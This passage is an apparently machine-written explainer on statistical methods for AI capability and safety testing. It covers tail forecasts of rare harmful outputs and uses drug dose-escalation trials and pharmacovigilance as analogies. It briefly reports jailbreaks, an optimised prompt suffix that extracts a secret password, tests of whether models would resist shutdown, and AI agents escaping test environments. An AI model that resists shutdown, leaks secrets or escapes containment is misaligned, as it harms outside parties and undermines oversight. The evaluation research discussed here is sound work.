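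Extreme-value statistics uses near misses to estimate the risk of rarer events. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-500-years flood from a century of river levels. They work out from the highest levels on record how quickly floods grow as they become rarer, then extend that trend beyond the record. Testers can do the same for a language model if they can measure how close each query came to a failure. One such measure is the query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the behaviour.

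### Fitting a line to the ten riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a few hundred test queries to the many thousands that a model might receive after release. Their method has five steps:

1. **Draw the test queries.** They should come from the same source as the queries expected after release. In the main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics.
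2. **Estimate each query's elicitation probability p.** The cheapest way is to compute the probability that the model gives one particular harmful sentence as its answer. This takes a single pass through the model and can measure probabilities far too small to find by sampling. A more realistic but much more expensive way is to sample many answers and count the harmful ones.
3. **Convert p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p).** The score has no upper or lower limit, so a line fitted to it can never predict a probability above 1.
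4. **Fit a line to the ten highest scores.** S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. With m test queries, it is roughly i/m at the i-th highest score. The line is ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where the slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer.
5. **Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release, n.**

The last step requires the score that one query in n exceeds, Q(n). By definition S(Q(n)) = 1/n, and the logarithm of 1/n is −ln n, so

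−ln n = aQ(n) + b

Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

The corresponding probability is exp(−e^(−Q(n))). Jones and colleagues print the second formula with −b instead of +b, which does not follow from the line above it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the correct version.

In an invented example, a tester scores 1,000 queries and fits a line with a slope of −3. On that line, one query in 1,000 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.000001, which is a score of −2.63. Going from 1,000 queries to 1,000,000 adds ln 1,000, or 6.91, to ln n. The score therefore rises by 6.91/3, or 2.30, to about −0.32. That converts to a probability of about 0.25, so the worst query in a million would produce a harmful answer about once in four tries.

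The sign also matters in this example. With b at −14.8, the misprinted formula would give the one-in-1,000 query a probability of 99.9% instead of 0.0001%.

The forecast is very sensitive to the slope. The one-in-a-million query would have a probability of 65% if the slope were −2 and about 9% if it were −4. Even when the tail is perfectly straight, a slope estimated from ten points has a standard error of at least about a third of its value, so a tester who found −3 could not rule out −2 or −4.

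Some theory supports the assumption of a straight line. Under broad conditions, the highest value in a large sample follows one of three families of distributions. For one, the Gumbel family, ln S is close to a straight line in the tail. Jones and colleagues expect their scores to belong to this family by analogy with the training of language models, where the logarithm of a model's error falls steadily with the logarithm of computing power. Drawing more queries and keeping the worst is a little like optimising for longer, but the analogy is loose, so the case for the line depends mostly on whether its forecasts are accurate.

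### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities. The last column gives their values for the invented example, assuming the line holds throughout the tail.

| Measure | Definition | Forecast for 1,000,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The highest elicitation probability among the n queries | About 25% |
| Behaviour frequency | The share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, here 50% | About 1 in 8 million |
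| Aggregate risk | The chance of at least one harmful answer if the model answers each query once | About 90% |

Aggregate risk is much higher here than worst-query risk because the small probabilities of many queries add up. The expected number of harmful answers is about 2.3 per million queries, although probably none of those queries would produce a harmful answer more than half the time. Jones and colleagues saw the same pattern in their data.

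If the tester had sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries, they would almost certainly have found nothing harmful. The rule of three would then have given an upper bound of 3,000 harmful answers per million queries, while the tail forecast gives an estimate of about two. Unlike the rule of three, however, the forecast requires an assumption about the shape of the tail, namely that a line fitted to ten points stays straight over a thousandfold extrapolation.

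### Results on models from 2024

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models from which Anthropic trained them. They compared their method, which fits a line to the top ten scores, with a simpler log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table gives the mean absolute error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low.

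| Misuse forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Underestimating worst-query risk is more dangerous than overestimating it. The line underestimated it 34% of the time, and the log-normal fit did so 72% of the time.

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of about 50. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all settings. The other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average to produce an average error of 1.7. For forecasts to 10,000 deployment queries, increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 cut the average error from 2.2 to 1.3.

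Most of these results concern the probability of one exact sentence, but a model can give the same information in many different words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 to 500 answers per query and checking each for a key term. Their forecasts of worst-query risk had an average error of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst query after release would be no worse than the worst in the test. This result is more encouraging for practical use, although the forecasts extended only to 10,000 queries.

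The researchers also looked at misaligned actions by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer multiple-choice questions, such as whether to resist being shut down, under about 100,000 sets of developer instructions. On individual questions, the line's average error was 0.06, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. When they combined the answers to ten questions into one score, neither method was clearly better.

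In all these experiments, the "deployment" was a larger test set, at most 1,000 times the size of the smaller one, because the researchers needed to know the true answer. Jones and colleagues suggest that forecasting for billions of queries takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. That seems optimistic, because going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold extrapolation, and any bend in the tail could cause a much larger error over that range.

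### When the tail is not a straight line

Schwarzer and Niekum traced some of the error to noise in the ten highest scores, which tends to make the forecast too high. This may be why Jones and colleagues underestimated the risk less than half the time. Another source is curvature. The forecast is too low if high scores become rare more slowly than the line implies, and too high if they become rare faster. The worst errors can occur when the test is missing a rare kind of query.

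The researchers built an example in which a test set could miss a rare kind of prompt. They instructed a model to keep a password secret, and about 0.3% of the prompts ended in a string of text that an algorithm had optimised to extract it. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. When the test set contained none, the line fitted to its results could describe only the ordinary prompts, however well it fitted them.

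The method also failed on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took user prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open-weight models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. An offensive first word is far less serious than instructions for a weapon, but the result is a reason not to rely on the 34% underestimation rate, which came from model-written prompts.

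The proposed remedy is to train the model until the forecast works. In the password game, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. But such training could also make the model worse, because a model that fails constantly is easy to predict. In one run without safeguards, the forecast improved while the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore blocks training signals that would raise a query's risk score.

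Another option is to estimate the shape of the tail instead of assuming it. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows how much data this needs. The standard method fits a generalised Pareto distribution to all scores above a high threshold. The distribution's shape parameter ξ is zero for an exponential tail, positive for a heavier one and negative for a tail with an upper limit.

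In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise ξ by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. The pilot had passed a standard goodness-of-fit test. Zhou calculated that reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 in ξ takes about 1,570 scores above the threshold, or roughly 31,000 prompts if the threshold is the 95th percentile.

Zhou also found that toxicity scores between 0 and 1 misrepresented the tail, because high scores cluster near 1. Three of the four models' scores failed the goodness-of-fit test at the 95th percentile. After a transformation that removed the upper limit, all four passed at the 99th percentile, with ξ near zero. These results give some support to Jones and colleagues' decisions to transform the probabilities and assume an exponential tail, but they cover only toxicity scores from four small open-weight models.

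### Estimating very small probabilities

The forecast also depends on the elicitation probabilities that go into it. If a harmful answer appears once in 10,000 samples, estimating its probability by ordinary sampling takes tens of thousands of answers to every query.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from this unsafe version, and then correct for the change. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, each appearance of that answer counts as 1/1,000. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers often lack.

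Estimates of how often rare outputs occur are useful because a single answer per query can easily miss them. When Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, always chose the most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of 313 harmful queries. With 10,000 random samples per query, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

Angell and colleagues then used their estimates to predict the worst-query risk on unseen queries. The predictions were good, but the test was easy. They had 25 rewordings of each of 309 queries and randomly assigned 30% of these to evaluation and 70% to deployment. The deployment set was little more than twice the size of the evaluation set, and most of its queries would have had other rewordings of the same original query in the evaluation set.

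Wu and Hilton had studied a related problem, estimating how often random inputs make a model produce a particular next word. They used transformers with one to four layers, which were small enough that they could establish the true probabilities from over four billion samples. The target words had probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 runs of the model.

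Importance sampling did best, but it has to find inputs that cause the behaviour, and if it finds none, the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton also tried fitting a distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolating from that, which can give a positive estimate even when nobody has found a triggering input. This method was less accurate than importance sampling but better than ordinary sampling.

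*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) presents a method that divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event could be six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance given the step before. The method usually did better than the best earlier extrapolation method when overestimates and underestimates were treated as equally bad. When underestimates were treated as much worse, the earlier method could do better because it tended to overestimate. A safety team that is also more concerned about underestimates might reasonably prefer a method that overestimates, provided the team knows roughly by how much.

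### A high quantile over queries, not the best method

Even a perfect tail forecast would not measure attainable capability, because a threat actor doesn't draw queries at random. The forecast estimates Q(n), a high quantile over a distribution of queries, whereas attainable capability, C(B), is a maximum over elicitation methods.

Suppose one query in 10 billion from the test source contains a phrase that always makes the model comply. A forecast for a million queries can be accurate without accounting for it, but someone who works out the phrase can put it in every query they send.

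A new method can also make the forecast wrong for everyone else. In the invented example above, the tester expected about two harmful answers per million queries. Suppose a new jailbreak spreads after release until 1% of queries use it, and it works 30% of the time. The worst-query risk rises only from about 25% to about 30%, but the expected number of harmful answers rises to 3,000 per million. The forecast was right for the old queries, but the mix of queries has since changed.

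Jones and colleagues say that they did not study such shifts and that real adversaries may adapt. In the password game, Schwarzer and Niekum restricted the test set to the mildest kind of prompt and drew the deployment set from the other kinds, and the squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two sources of queries can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have very different worst cases once the number of queries is large enough. A developer therefore can't justify the forecast just by showing that test queries resemble real ones overall.

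New tools or further training change the elicitation probability of every query, so the tester has to score the queries again and fit a new line.

Testers can instead search directly for the worst queries, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that such a search can find where and how a model fails without measuring how likely those failures are under a reference distribution of prompts. Jones and colleagues note that testers may also find failures too rare ever to occur in practice, or miss the important ones by searching in the wrong place.

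Tail forecasts can still help testers plan a search. Jones and colleagues considered a tester with a fixed budget who wants the single most effective attack query and can use either a cheap model or an expensive one to write the queries. Forecasts based on a small sample from each model identified the better one 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. This use comes closer to measuring attainable capability because it estimates what a particular search would find if it ran for longer, but it can't predict what a different kind of search would find.

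## Dose-escalation trials and rising elicitation effort

Tail forecasts keep the elicitation method fixed and vary the queries. Testers can also raise elicitation effort step by step and measure how the model's success rate changes. Cancer researchers do something similar when they first test a new drug in people. They start with a small dose and raise it until the side effects become too severe, and statisticians have worked for about fifty years on how to choose the steps.

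### First-in-human trials

Researchers start with low doses because animal studies can be a poor guide to what people will tolerate. *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* (Wheeler, Mander and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial of rViscumin, a drug for solid tumours. The first patient received 1% of the maximum tolerated dose in dogs. The researchers eventually settled on a dose 560 times as large as the first.

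The side effects that stop escalation are called dose-limiting toxicities. Researchers list them before the trial and count only those that occur within a set period, usually the first cycle of treatment. Hather and Mackey (2008) explain in *Some notable properties of the standard oncology phase I design* that researchers count a listed event unless they can show it is unrelated to the drug. This is deliberately cautious, since some of these events will come from the patient's cancer or other medicines.

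The maximum tolerated dose, γ, is then the dose at which

Pr(dose-limiting toxicity | dose = γ) = θ

where θ is a target that the researchers choose. They often set it between 20% and 35%, which would be an alarming rate of severe harm in most of medicine. But the volunteers usually have advanced cancer and few other options, and some of them benefit. Rogatko, Cook-Wiens and colleagues (2015), in *Escalation with Overdose Control is More Efficient and Safer than Accelerated Titration*, cite a review of American phase 1 cancer trials in which 10.6% of 10,402 patients responded to treatment.

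### The 3+3 design

Most of these trials use a simple set of rules known as the 3+3 design:

1. Three patients take the lowest dose. If none has a dose-limiting toxicity, the next three take the next dose up.
2. If one of the three has a dose-limiting toxicity, three more patients take the same dose. The researchers go up only if none of these three has one.
3. If two or more patients at a dose have dose-limiting toxicities, escalation stops and the dose below becomes the maximum tolerated dose. (In some versions, the researchers first treat three more patients at the lower dose if only three have taken it.)

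If the true toxicity rate at a dose is p, the chance of going past it is

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³

The first term is the chance that none of the first three patients has a toxicity. The second is the chance that exactly one of them does and none of the next three does.

| True toxicity rate | None in the first three | One in the first three, none in the next three | Chance of escalating |
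|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72.9% | 17.7% | 90.6% |
| 30% | 34.3% | 15.1% | 49.4% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 4.7% | 17.2% |

The design therefore has about a one-in-six chance of escalating past a dose that seriously harms half of patients, and about a one-in-eleven chance of stopping at a dose that seriously harms only a tenth of them.

Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander (2016), in *AplusB*, calculated results for whole trials. In one example, four doses have true toxicity rates of 5%, 10%, 33% and 60%. The 3+3 design selects the 10% dose half the time, although many researchers believe it targets a rate of 33%. The trial also produces very little data at the selected dose. Without de-escalation, it ends with either no toxicities in three patients, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 71% for the toxicity rate, or one in six, which gives 0.4% to 64%.

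Hather and Mackey identify a more basic problem, which is that the design has no explicit estimand (a stated quantity to estimate). Researchers call the dose that the rules produce the maximum tolerated dose, but its toxicity rate depends on the shape of the unknown dose-toxicity curve, and might be 20% for one drug and 30% for another. An elicitation team has the same problem if it tries harder until progress slows, then reports the last score as the model's limit without saying which budget the score refers to.

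Many trials never reach the toxic range. *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*, a review of trials from 2020 to 2022, found that 48% of escalation trials did not reach a maximum tolerated dose. Practical problems can also stop a trial early. In *A phase I study of pazopanib in combination with escalating doses*, Chow, Santana-Davila and colleagues (2017) planned to give thyroid cancer patients a fixed dose of pazopanib with rising doses of radioactive iodine. The first patient had a dose-limiting toxicity, so they expanded the group to six. After further serious effects on patients' blood and slow recruitment, they ended the study at the first iodine dose.

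Starting at a low dose also means that the early patients are unlikely to benefit. Accelerated titration is a variant that treats one patient per dose and can roughly double the dose each time, then switches to groups of three when side effects appear. *Accelerated titration designs* (Dancey, Freidlin and Rubinstein, 2006) reports simulations based on 20 real trials. With the standard design, an average of 23 patients per trial never had even a moderate side effect, a sign that their dose was probably too low. That average fell below five with the fastest accelerated designs, which also raised the dose for patients already in the trial.

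### The continual reassessment method

The 3+3 design bases each decision only on patients at the current dose. *Continual reassessment method* (O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher, 1990) proposed fitting a curve to the results from all doses and giving the next patient the dose that seems closest to the target.

Doctors first state the toxicity rate they expect at each dose. These guesses, d₁, d₂ and so on, are the skeleton. A common model then adjusts all of them with a single parameter:

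toxicity rate at dose i = dᵢᵃ

If a = 1, the guesses were right. If a is below 1, every dose is more toxic than the doctors expected, and if a is above 1, every dose is less toxic.

Suppose the target is 20% and the doctors expect that rate at the third of five doses. They give that dose to three patients, and one has a dose-limiting toxicity. The value of *a* that best fits this result solves 0.20ᵃ = 1/3, which gives *a* = 0.68. The doctors can then revise all five estimates with this value.

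| Dose | Expected toxicity rate | Estimate after one toxicity in three patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 13% |
| 2 | 10% | 21% |
| 3 | 20% | 33% |
| 4 | 30% | 44% |
| 5 | 50% | 62% |

The next patients would take the second dose, which nobody has tried yet. Under the 3+3 design, three more patients would take the third dose. Three patients provide very little evidence, and a Bayesian version of the method would change the estimates less because it also gives weight to the doctors' initial beliefs.

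Wheeler, Mander and colleagues describe a leukaemia trial that used the Bayesian version with a target toxicity rate of 33%. After three patients took the lowest dose without a dose-limiting toxicity, the fitted curve pointed to the highest of the five doses, twelve times the lowest. The doctors refused and gave the third dose. One of the next three patients had a toxicity, and the trial moved to the fourth dose, where 4 of 12 patients had one. The trial stopped after 18 patients, with an estimated toxicity rate of 36% at the fourth dose, which became the maximum tolerated dose.

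The method is usually better than the 3+3 design at finding the right dose, but it's still unreliable in small trials. *Phase I oncology trials incorporating patient choice of dose* reports that the method picked the correct one of six doses about 45% of the time in the first simulated scenario of the 1990 paper.

O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher argued that the overall shape of the curve is "of little interest" in these trials. Their model has to be roughly right only near the target, where most patients are treated. Its estimates for doses far from the target can be badly wrong without affecting which dose is chosen, but these errors matter a great deal if those are the doses of interest.

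### Escalation with overdose control

In *Cancer phase I clinical trials* (1998), Babb, Rogatko and Zacks added a limit on the risk of overdosing. Their method approaches the maximum tolerated dose as fast as possible while keeping the predicted share of patients who receive more than that dose at or below a chosen value α.

After each patient, the researchers calculate a probability distribution for the maximum tolerated dose, γ. The next patient receives the dose x for which

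Pr(γ < x | data so far) = α

A typical α is 25%. Suppose the researchers think there is a 25% chance that the maximum tolerated dose is below 140 mg and a 50% chance that it is below 200 mg. The next patient gets 140 mg rather than the median estimate of 200 mg. The 25% is the chance that 140 mg is above the maximum tolerated dose, which differs from the patient's chance of toxicity. As evidence accumulates, the distribution narrows and the recommended dose moves closer to the median.

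In the 1998 simulations, escalation with overdose control gave fewer patients an overdose than the continual reassessment method and estimated the maximum tolerated dose about as accurately. Rogatko and colleagues later compared it with accelerated titration. When the true maximum tolerated dose was at the bottom of the range and accelerated titration started there, about half the patients had dose-limiting toxicities under some versions of accelerated titration. Overdose control kept the rate near its 33% target. Rogatko helped invent overdose control, so independent comparisons would be more persuasive.

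That comparison followed a dispute with the FDA, which in 2012 rejected a trial protocol that used overdose control and required accelerated titration instead. The agency told the researchers never to more than double the dose, to slow down after the first moderate side effect, and not to escalate if a third of the patients at a dose had dose-limiting toxicities, whatever the statistical model recommended. Rogatko and colleagues considered this a step backwards, and pointed out that the FDA had approved the method before. But fixed limits protect patients from errors in the model, as the doctors' refusal did in the leukaemia trial.

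### Project Optimus

Researchers use all these designs to find the maximum tolerated dose, on the assumption that a higher dose will treat the cancer better. That is often true of chemotherapy, which kills dividing cells. Hather and Mackey warned in 2008 that this might not hold for newer drugs that act on a particular molecule. Once such a drug has blocked nearly all of its target, a higher dose may add side effects without adding benefit.

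The FDA's cancer centre launched Project Optimus in 2021 to change how companies choose doses. A toxicity rate from the first few weeks of treatment is a poor guide to milder side effects that last for months, and patients often take newer cancer drugs for much longer than chemotherapy. Some find the approved dose hard to tolerate and have to reduce it or stop. The FDA now encourages companies to compare several doses, preferably in a randomised trial, and to weigh benefit against long-term tolerability before seeking approval.

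The change makes cancer trials less like capability tests. Doctors want the dose that best balances benefit and harm, which may be well below the highest dose patients can tolerate. A tester who wants to know the worst a model can do has no similar reason to limit elicitation effort.

### Effort as a dose

To apply a dose-escalation design to an elicitation experiment, testers could match the parts as follows:

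| Dose-escalation trial | Elicitation experiment |
|---|---|
| Dose | Effort spent on elicitation |
| One patient at that dose | One run of the model after that much effort |
| Dose-limiting toxicity | Dangerous success |
| Target toxicity rate | A success rate that would change a safety decision |
| Maximum tolerated dose | The most effort at which the success rate stays at or below that target |

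Mapping elicitation effort to success rate is a useful way to estimate how little a threat actor could spend to reach a given success rate. A model that breaks into a server 20% of the time after $500 of effort is a more widespread danger than one that needs $500,000 to reach the same rate. METR's time horizon is similar, but it uses task length instead of effort and sets the target success rate at 50%.

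But testers who want to measure attainable capability need the success rate at the greatest effort a threat actor might plausibly make. That effort may be far above the level at which the model reaches the target success rate, so a design that concentrates runs near that level would collect little evidence at the higher effort.

Suppose testers find a 20% success rate after 100 hours of expert work. The table shows three curves that pass through that point. In the first two, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) grow at a steady rate as effort increases.

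| Expert hours | Odds triple with each tenfold increase | Odds rise eightfold with each tenfold increase | Same as the first curve, but flat after 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 3% | 8% |
| 100 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 43% | 67% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 94% | 20% |

Thirty runs after 10 hours of work would produce about two successes on the first curve and one on the second, so testers could hardly tell the two curves apart. No amount of testing below 100 hours can distinguish the first curve from the third. This wouldn't matter in a dose-finding trial with a target of 20%, because all three curves lead to the same dose. But a safety decision about a group that can spend 10,000 hours depends on which curve is right, because the success rates at that point range from 20% to 94%.

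Dose is also a single number, whereas an elicitation budget includes skill, time, money, computing power and model access. Four levels of each would give 1,024 combinations, many with no natural order. For example, there is no general rule for whether a week of fine-tuning is a higher dose than a month of prompt writing. Statisticians have extended the continual reassessment method to drug combinations, but usually for two or three drugs whose toxicity they expect to rise with the dose of each.

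That expectation is central to dose finding. *Improving Maximum Tolerated Dose Selection in Model‐Assisted Designs for Phase I Trials* describes the assumption that toxicity rises steadily with dose as general in cancer research. When a higher dose seems safer than a lower one, researchers normally attribute the result to chance. Hather and Mackey show that the 3+3 design is equivalent to a form of isotonic regression, which averages neighbouring results until the estimates never fall as the dose rises.

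Extra effort can make a model perform worse. In ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra on the Standard harness, the model scored 35.2% with reasoning effort set to none and 17.5% with it set to low. Isotonic regression with equal weights would replace both scores with 26.4%. If the drop was real, that estimate is too low for the better setting, which is the one a threat actor would use. Testers should therefore keep the best method found so far instead of assuming that the latest one is better.

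Elicitation effort also differs from a dose because people can copy a published method without repeating most of the effort that went into finding it, whereas every patient has to take the full dose to get its effect.

A toxicity rate is also an average over patients. In an example from Dancey and colleagues, researchers would choose a drug dose with a toxicity rate below 30% in the typical patient. At that dose, the rate was at least 40% in patients one standard deviation more sensitive. Elicitation teams also vary, so an average over teams can hide a method that only the best of them found.

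Researchers also use the maximum tolerated dose to set the doses in later trials, and doctors control how much their patients receive. The testers' last step doesn't limit threat actors in this way, since they can carry on for another year after the testers run out of money. A model that has shown no dangerous success by the last step is therefore like a drug whose trial never reached the toxic range. The testers know what happened up to that point, but they need an argument about safety margins for anything beyond it.

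### What elicitation teams can borrow

Testers can still borrow from these designs by planning the steps in advance, for example a plain prompt, a day of prompt work, a week with custom tools, and a month that includes fine-tuning. If they measure the model on fresh tasks at each step, readers can see how much each increase in effort added, which a single final score would not show. Multiplying the effort by a constant at each step covers a wide range in few steps, as doubling the dose does in accelerated titration.

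A curve fitted to those measurements can show whether performance was still rising when testing stopped. If the success rate went from 5% to 12% to 25% over the last three steps, the last score is a poor estimate of the model's limit. A flat stretch is more reassuring, but the team may just have run out of ideas. Testers can use the curve to decide whether another month of work is worthwhile, but they shouldn't report an extrapolation from it as a measured capability.

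Drug trials also use moderate side effects as a warning of severe ones. For one drug that Dancey and colleagues analysed, moderate toxicity appeared about four dose levels before severe toxicity. Partial progress could serve the same purpose in elicitation. If a model completes 5 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack at one level of effort and 20 at the next, testers have reason to expect full success soon, and can first tighten security or raise effort in smaller increments. The gap between moderate and severe toxicity varies by drug, and testers would have to learn the gap between partial and full success separately for each type of task.

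Stopping rules need more adjustment. In the rViscumin trial, the researchers planned to stop once there was more than a 90% chance that the next five patients would all receive the same dose. An elicitation team could similarly stop when further work is unlikely to change its decision. More effort may add little once the team has found a dangerous capability that it can reproduce. Until then, a lack of recent progress is weaker grounds for stopping, because one new idea can change the result more than hundreds of runs with the old method.

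### When the test itself is hazardous

In the mapping above, a dangerous success counts as a toxicity, but testers are usually trying to produce one in a safe copy of the target. Harm caused by the test itself is a much closer equivalent to toxicity. CSIS describes how AI agents under test reached real systems outside their test environments in 2026.

For this hazard, the dose could be the access testers give an agent, such as more tools, longer unsupervised runs or an internet connection. A toxicity would be any action outside the permitted environment. Overdose control would mean granting the next level of access only if the predicted chance that it is too dangerous stays below a fixed limit. FDA's conditions suggest that it would also be sensible to cap each increase in access, whatever the statistical model predicts.

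The acceptable rate of harm would have to be much lower than in cancer trials, because patients in a phase 1 trial consent to the risk and may benefit from the drug, whereas a company whose servers an agent breaks into has not consented. A 3+3 design would be far too permissive. If an agent escaped in 1 run in 10, testers who followed the design would still move to the next level of access 91% of the time.

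Testers need 299 runs without an escape at each level to get the 95% upper confidence limit on the escape rate below 1%. They couldn't do enough runs to establish lower limits, so they would have to rely mostly on the strength of the containment and on their assumptions about the agent.

Testers also need to find out about an escape before they grant more access. Hather and Mackey note that researchers sometimes recognise a side effect as dose-limiting only after several patients have had it, when others may already be on a higher dose. An agent's records can be too long for anyone to read in full, so testers are likely to notice an escape similarly late unless they review the records before each step.

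Restricting an agent's internet access or running time as a precaution can lead to under-elicitation. Testers can reduce this risk by using realistic simulated networks, which let them increase the agent's effort and give it more tools without giving it access to real targets.

### Thorough QT studies

Two other medical designs are closer to capability testing because they deliberately push exposure to an extreme. One is the thorough QT study, which ICH described in its E14 guideline in 2005. The QT interval is a stretch of the heartbeat on an electrocardiogram. Some drugs lengthen it, which can lead to a fatal disturbance of the heart's rhythm. This is too rare to see in a normal trial, so researchers measure the interval instead.

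In the usual design, healthy volunteers take the drug at its normal dose and, if it is safe, at a much higher one. The higher dose is meant to reproduce the unusually high blood levels that some patients reach, for instance because another medicine slows the drug's removal from the body. Researchers also test a placebo and a drug already known to lengthen the interval.

The study is negative if the upper limit of the one-sided 95% confidence interval for the mean effect is below 10 milliseconds at every time point. With an estimated effect d and a standard error SE, the condition at each point is

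d + 1.645 × SE < 10

An estimated effect of 4 milliseconds gives an upper limit of 7.3 if the standard error is 2, which passes, and 10.6 if the standard error is 4, which fails. A small study therefore makes it harder to clear the drug. A non-inferiority trial of uplift uses the same logic.

Such trials include the known drug because careless work can hide an effect. If the researchers can't detect the lengthening it causes, a negative result for the new drug means little. Capability testers could adopt this check by running their elicitation procedure on a model known to have a hidden ability. If they failed to draw it out, they would have little reason to trust their failure to find the same ability in a new model.

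A thorough QT study still estimates a mean. Suppose a drug lengthens the interval by 60 milliseconds in 2% of people and by 3 milliseconds in everyone else. The mean effect is 4.1 milliseconds, and the result of a precise study would be negative. ICH also asks researchers to count people with unusually large changes, but a study of a few dozen volunteers may include nobody from the sensitive 2%.

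### Maximal usage trials

The FDA uses maximal usage trials to find out how much of a skin product enters the blood. Researchers apply the product at the highest strength, over the largest area of skin and as often as its label allows. If the product treats a skin disease, they choose patients with severe disease, because damaged skin may absorb more. For a sunscreen, they may cover about three-quarters of the body several times a day.

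This design handles several kinds of exposure at once, which a single dose scale can't do. Researchers have good reason to expect more absorption from a larger area, a higher strength and more frequent use, so they can set all three to the maximum and treat the result as a demanding case. Elicitation methods combine less predictably. A longer prompt, more tools and more reasoning may interfere with one another, so testers can't assume that the highest settings together make the best configuration.

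The label also gives a maximal usage trial a definite upper limit. Capability testers have to set their own limit by deciding which threat actor to represent and what that actor could spend. The closest equivalent for AI would be an uplift trial that gives trained participants the best tools known. But like the two medical designs, it would still estimate a mean over its participants.

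## Watching for harm after release

Even a rigorous drug trial ends before most patients have taken the drug. Regulators then rely on pharmacovigilance, which starts with spontaneous reports. A doctor, pharmacist or patient who suspects that a medicine caused an injury reports it to the regulator or the manufacturer. Analysts search these reports for drugs and injuries that appear together unusually often. They call such a pairing a signal, meaning a suspicion strong enough to investigate.

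The reports have two large gaps. First, most harms never reach the database. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies of under-reporting in 2006 and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. At that rate, a drug with 20 reports of liver failure would have about 330 actual cases. Second, the reports don't show how many people took the drug, because nobody files a report about taking a drug without trouble.

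Investigators therefore follow up a signal with studies that count everyone who took the drug, as the methoxyflurane researchers did. Unless these studies are randomised, investigators can blame the drug for harm that stems from the reason doctors prescribed it. Hammad and colleagues give the example of COX-2 inhibitors, painkillers that doctors tend to choose for patients already at risk of stomach bleeding. Those patients bleed more often than others, so the drugs can appear to cause bleeding even if they don't. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication. Detection bias is another problem, since doctors who watch one group of patients more closely will find more harm in it.

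If the follow-up confirms the harm, the regulator can add a warning to the label, restrict who may take the drug, or have it withdrawn.

### The proportional reporting ratio

Analysts need a way to pick out signals without knowing how many people took each drug. One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio, or PRR. It compares the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular injury with the share for all other drugs. Suppose a database holds these reports:

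| | Liver failure | Other injuries | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The drug** | a = 20 | b = 980 | 1,000 |
| **All other drugs** | c = 100 | d = 49,900 | 50,000 |

The ratio is

PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)] = (20/1,000) / (100/50,000) = 2% / 0.2% = 10

*Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* lists a typical set of criteria for a signal: a ratio of at least 2, at least three cases, a chi-squared statistic of at least 4, and a 95% confidence interval entirely above 1. The invented drug easily meets all four, with an interval from about 6.2 to 16.1 and a chi-squared statistic of about 135.

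The 1,000 in the calculation is a number of reports, not patients, so a ratio of 10 does not mean that the drug makes liver failure ten times as likely. The ratio would be 10 whether the 20 cases occurred among 20,000 patients or 2 million.

The ratio can also change when the danger has not. If a news story about nausea prompts another 1,000 reports of nausea from the drug, liver failure falls to 1% of the drug's reports and the ratio falls to 5. A news story about liver failure could raise the ratio. If a drug doubled the rate of every injury, its reports could have the same mix of injuries as before, giving each injury a ratio of 1. *Venous Thromboembolism and Bleeding with Temozolomide-, Bevacizumab-, and Nitrosourea-Based Therapy in Glioma*, a study of cancer drugs that uses a similar measure, therefore treats its results as hypotheses, not as estimates of absolute risk or proof of cause.

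### Rofecoxib

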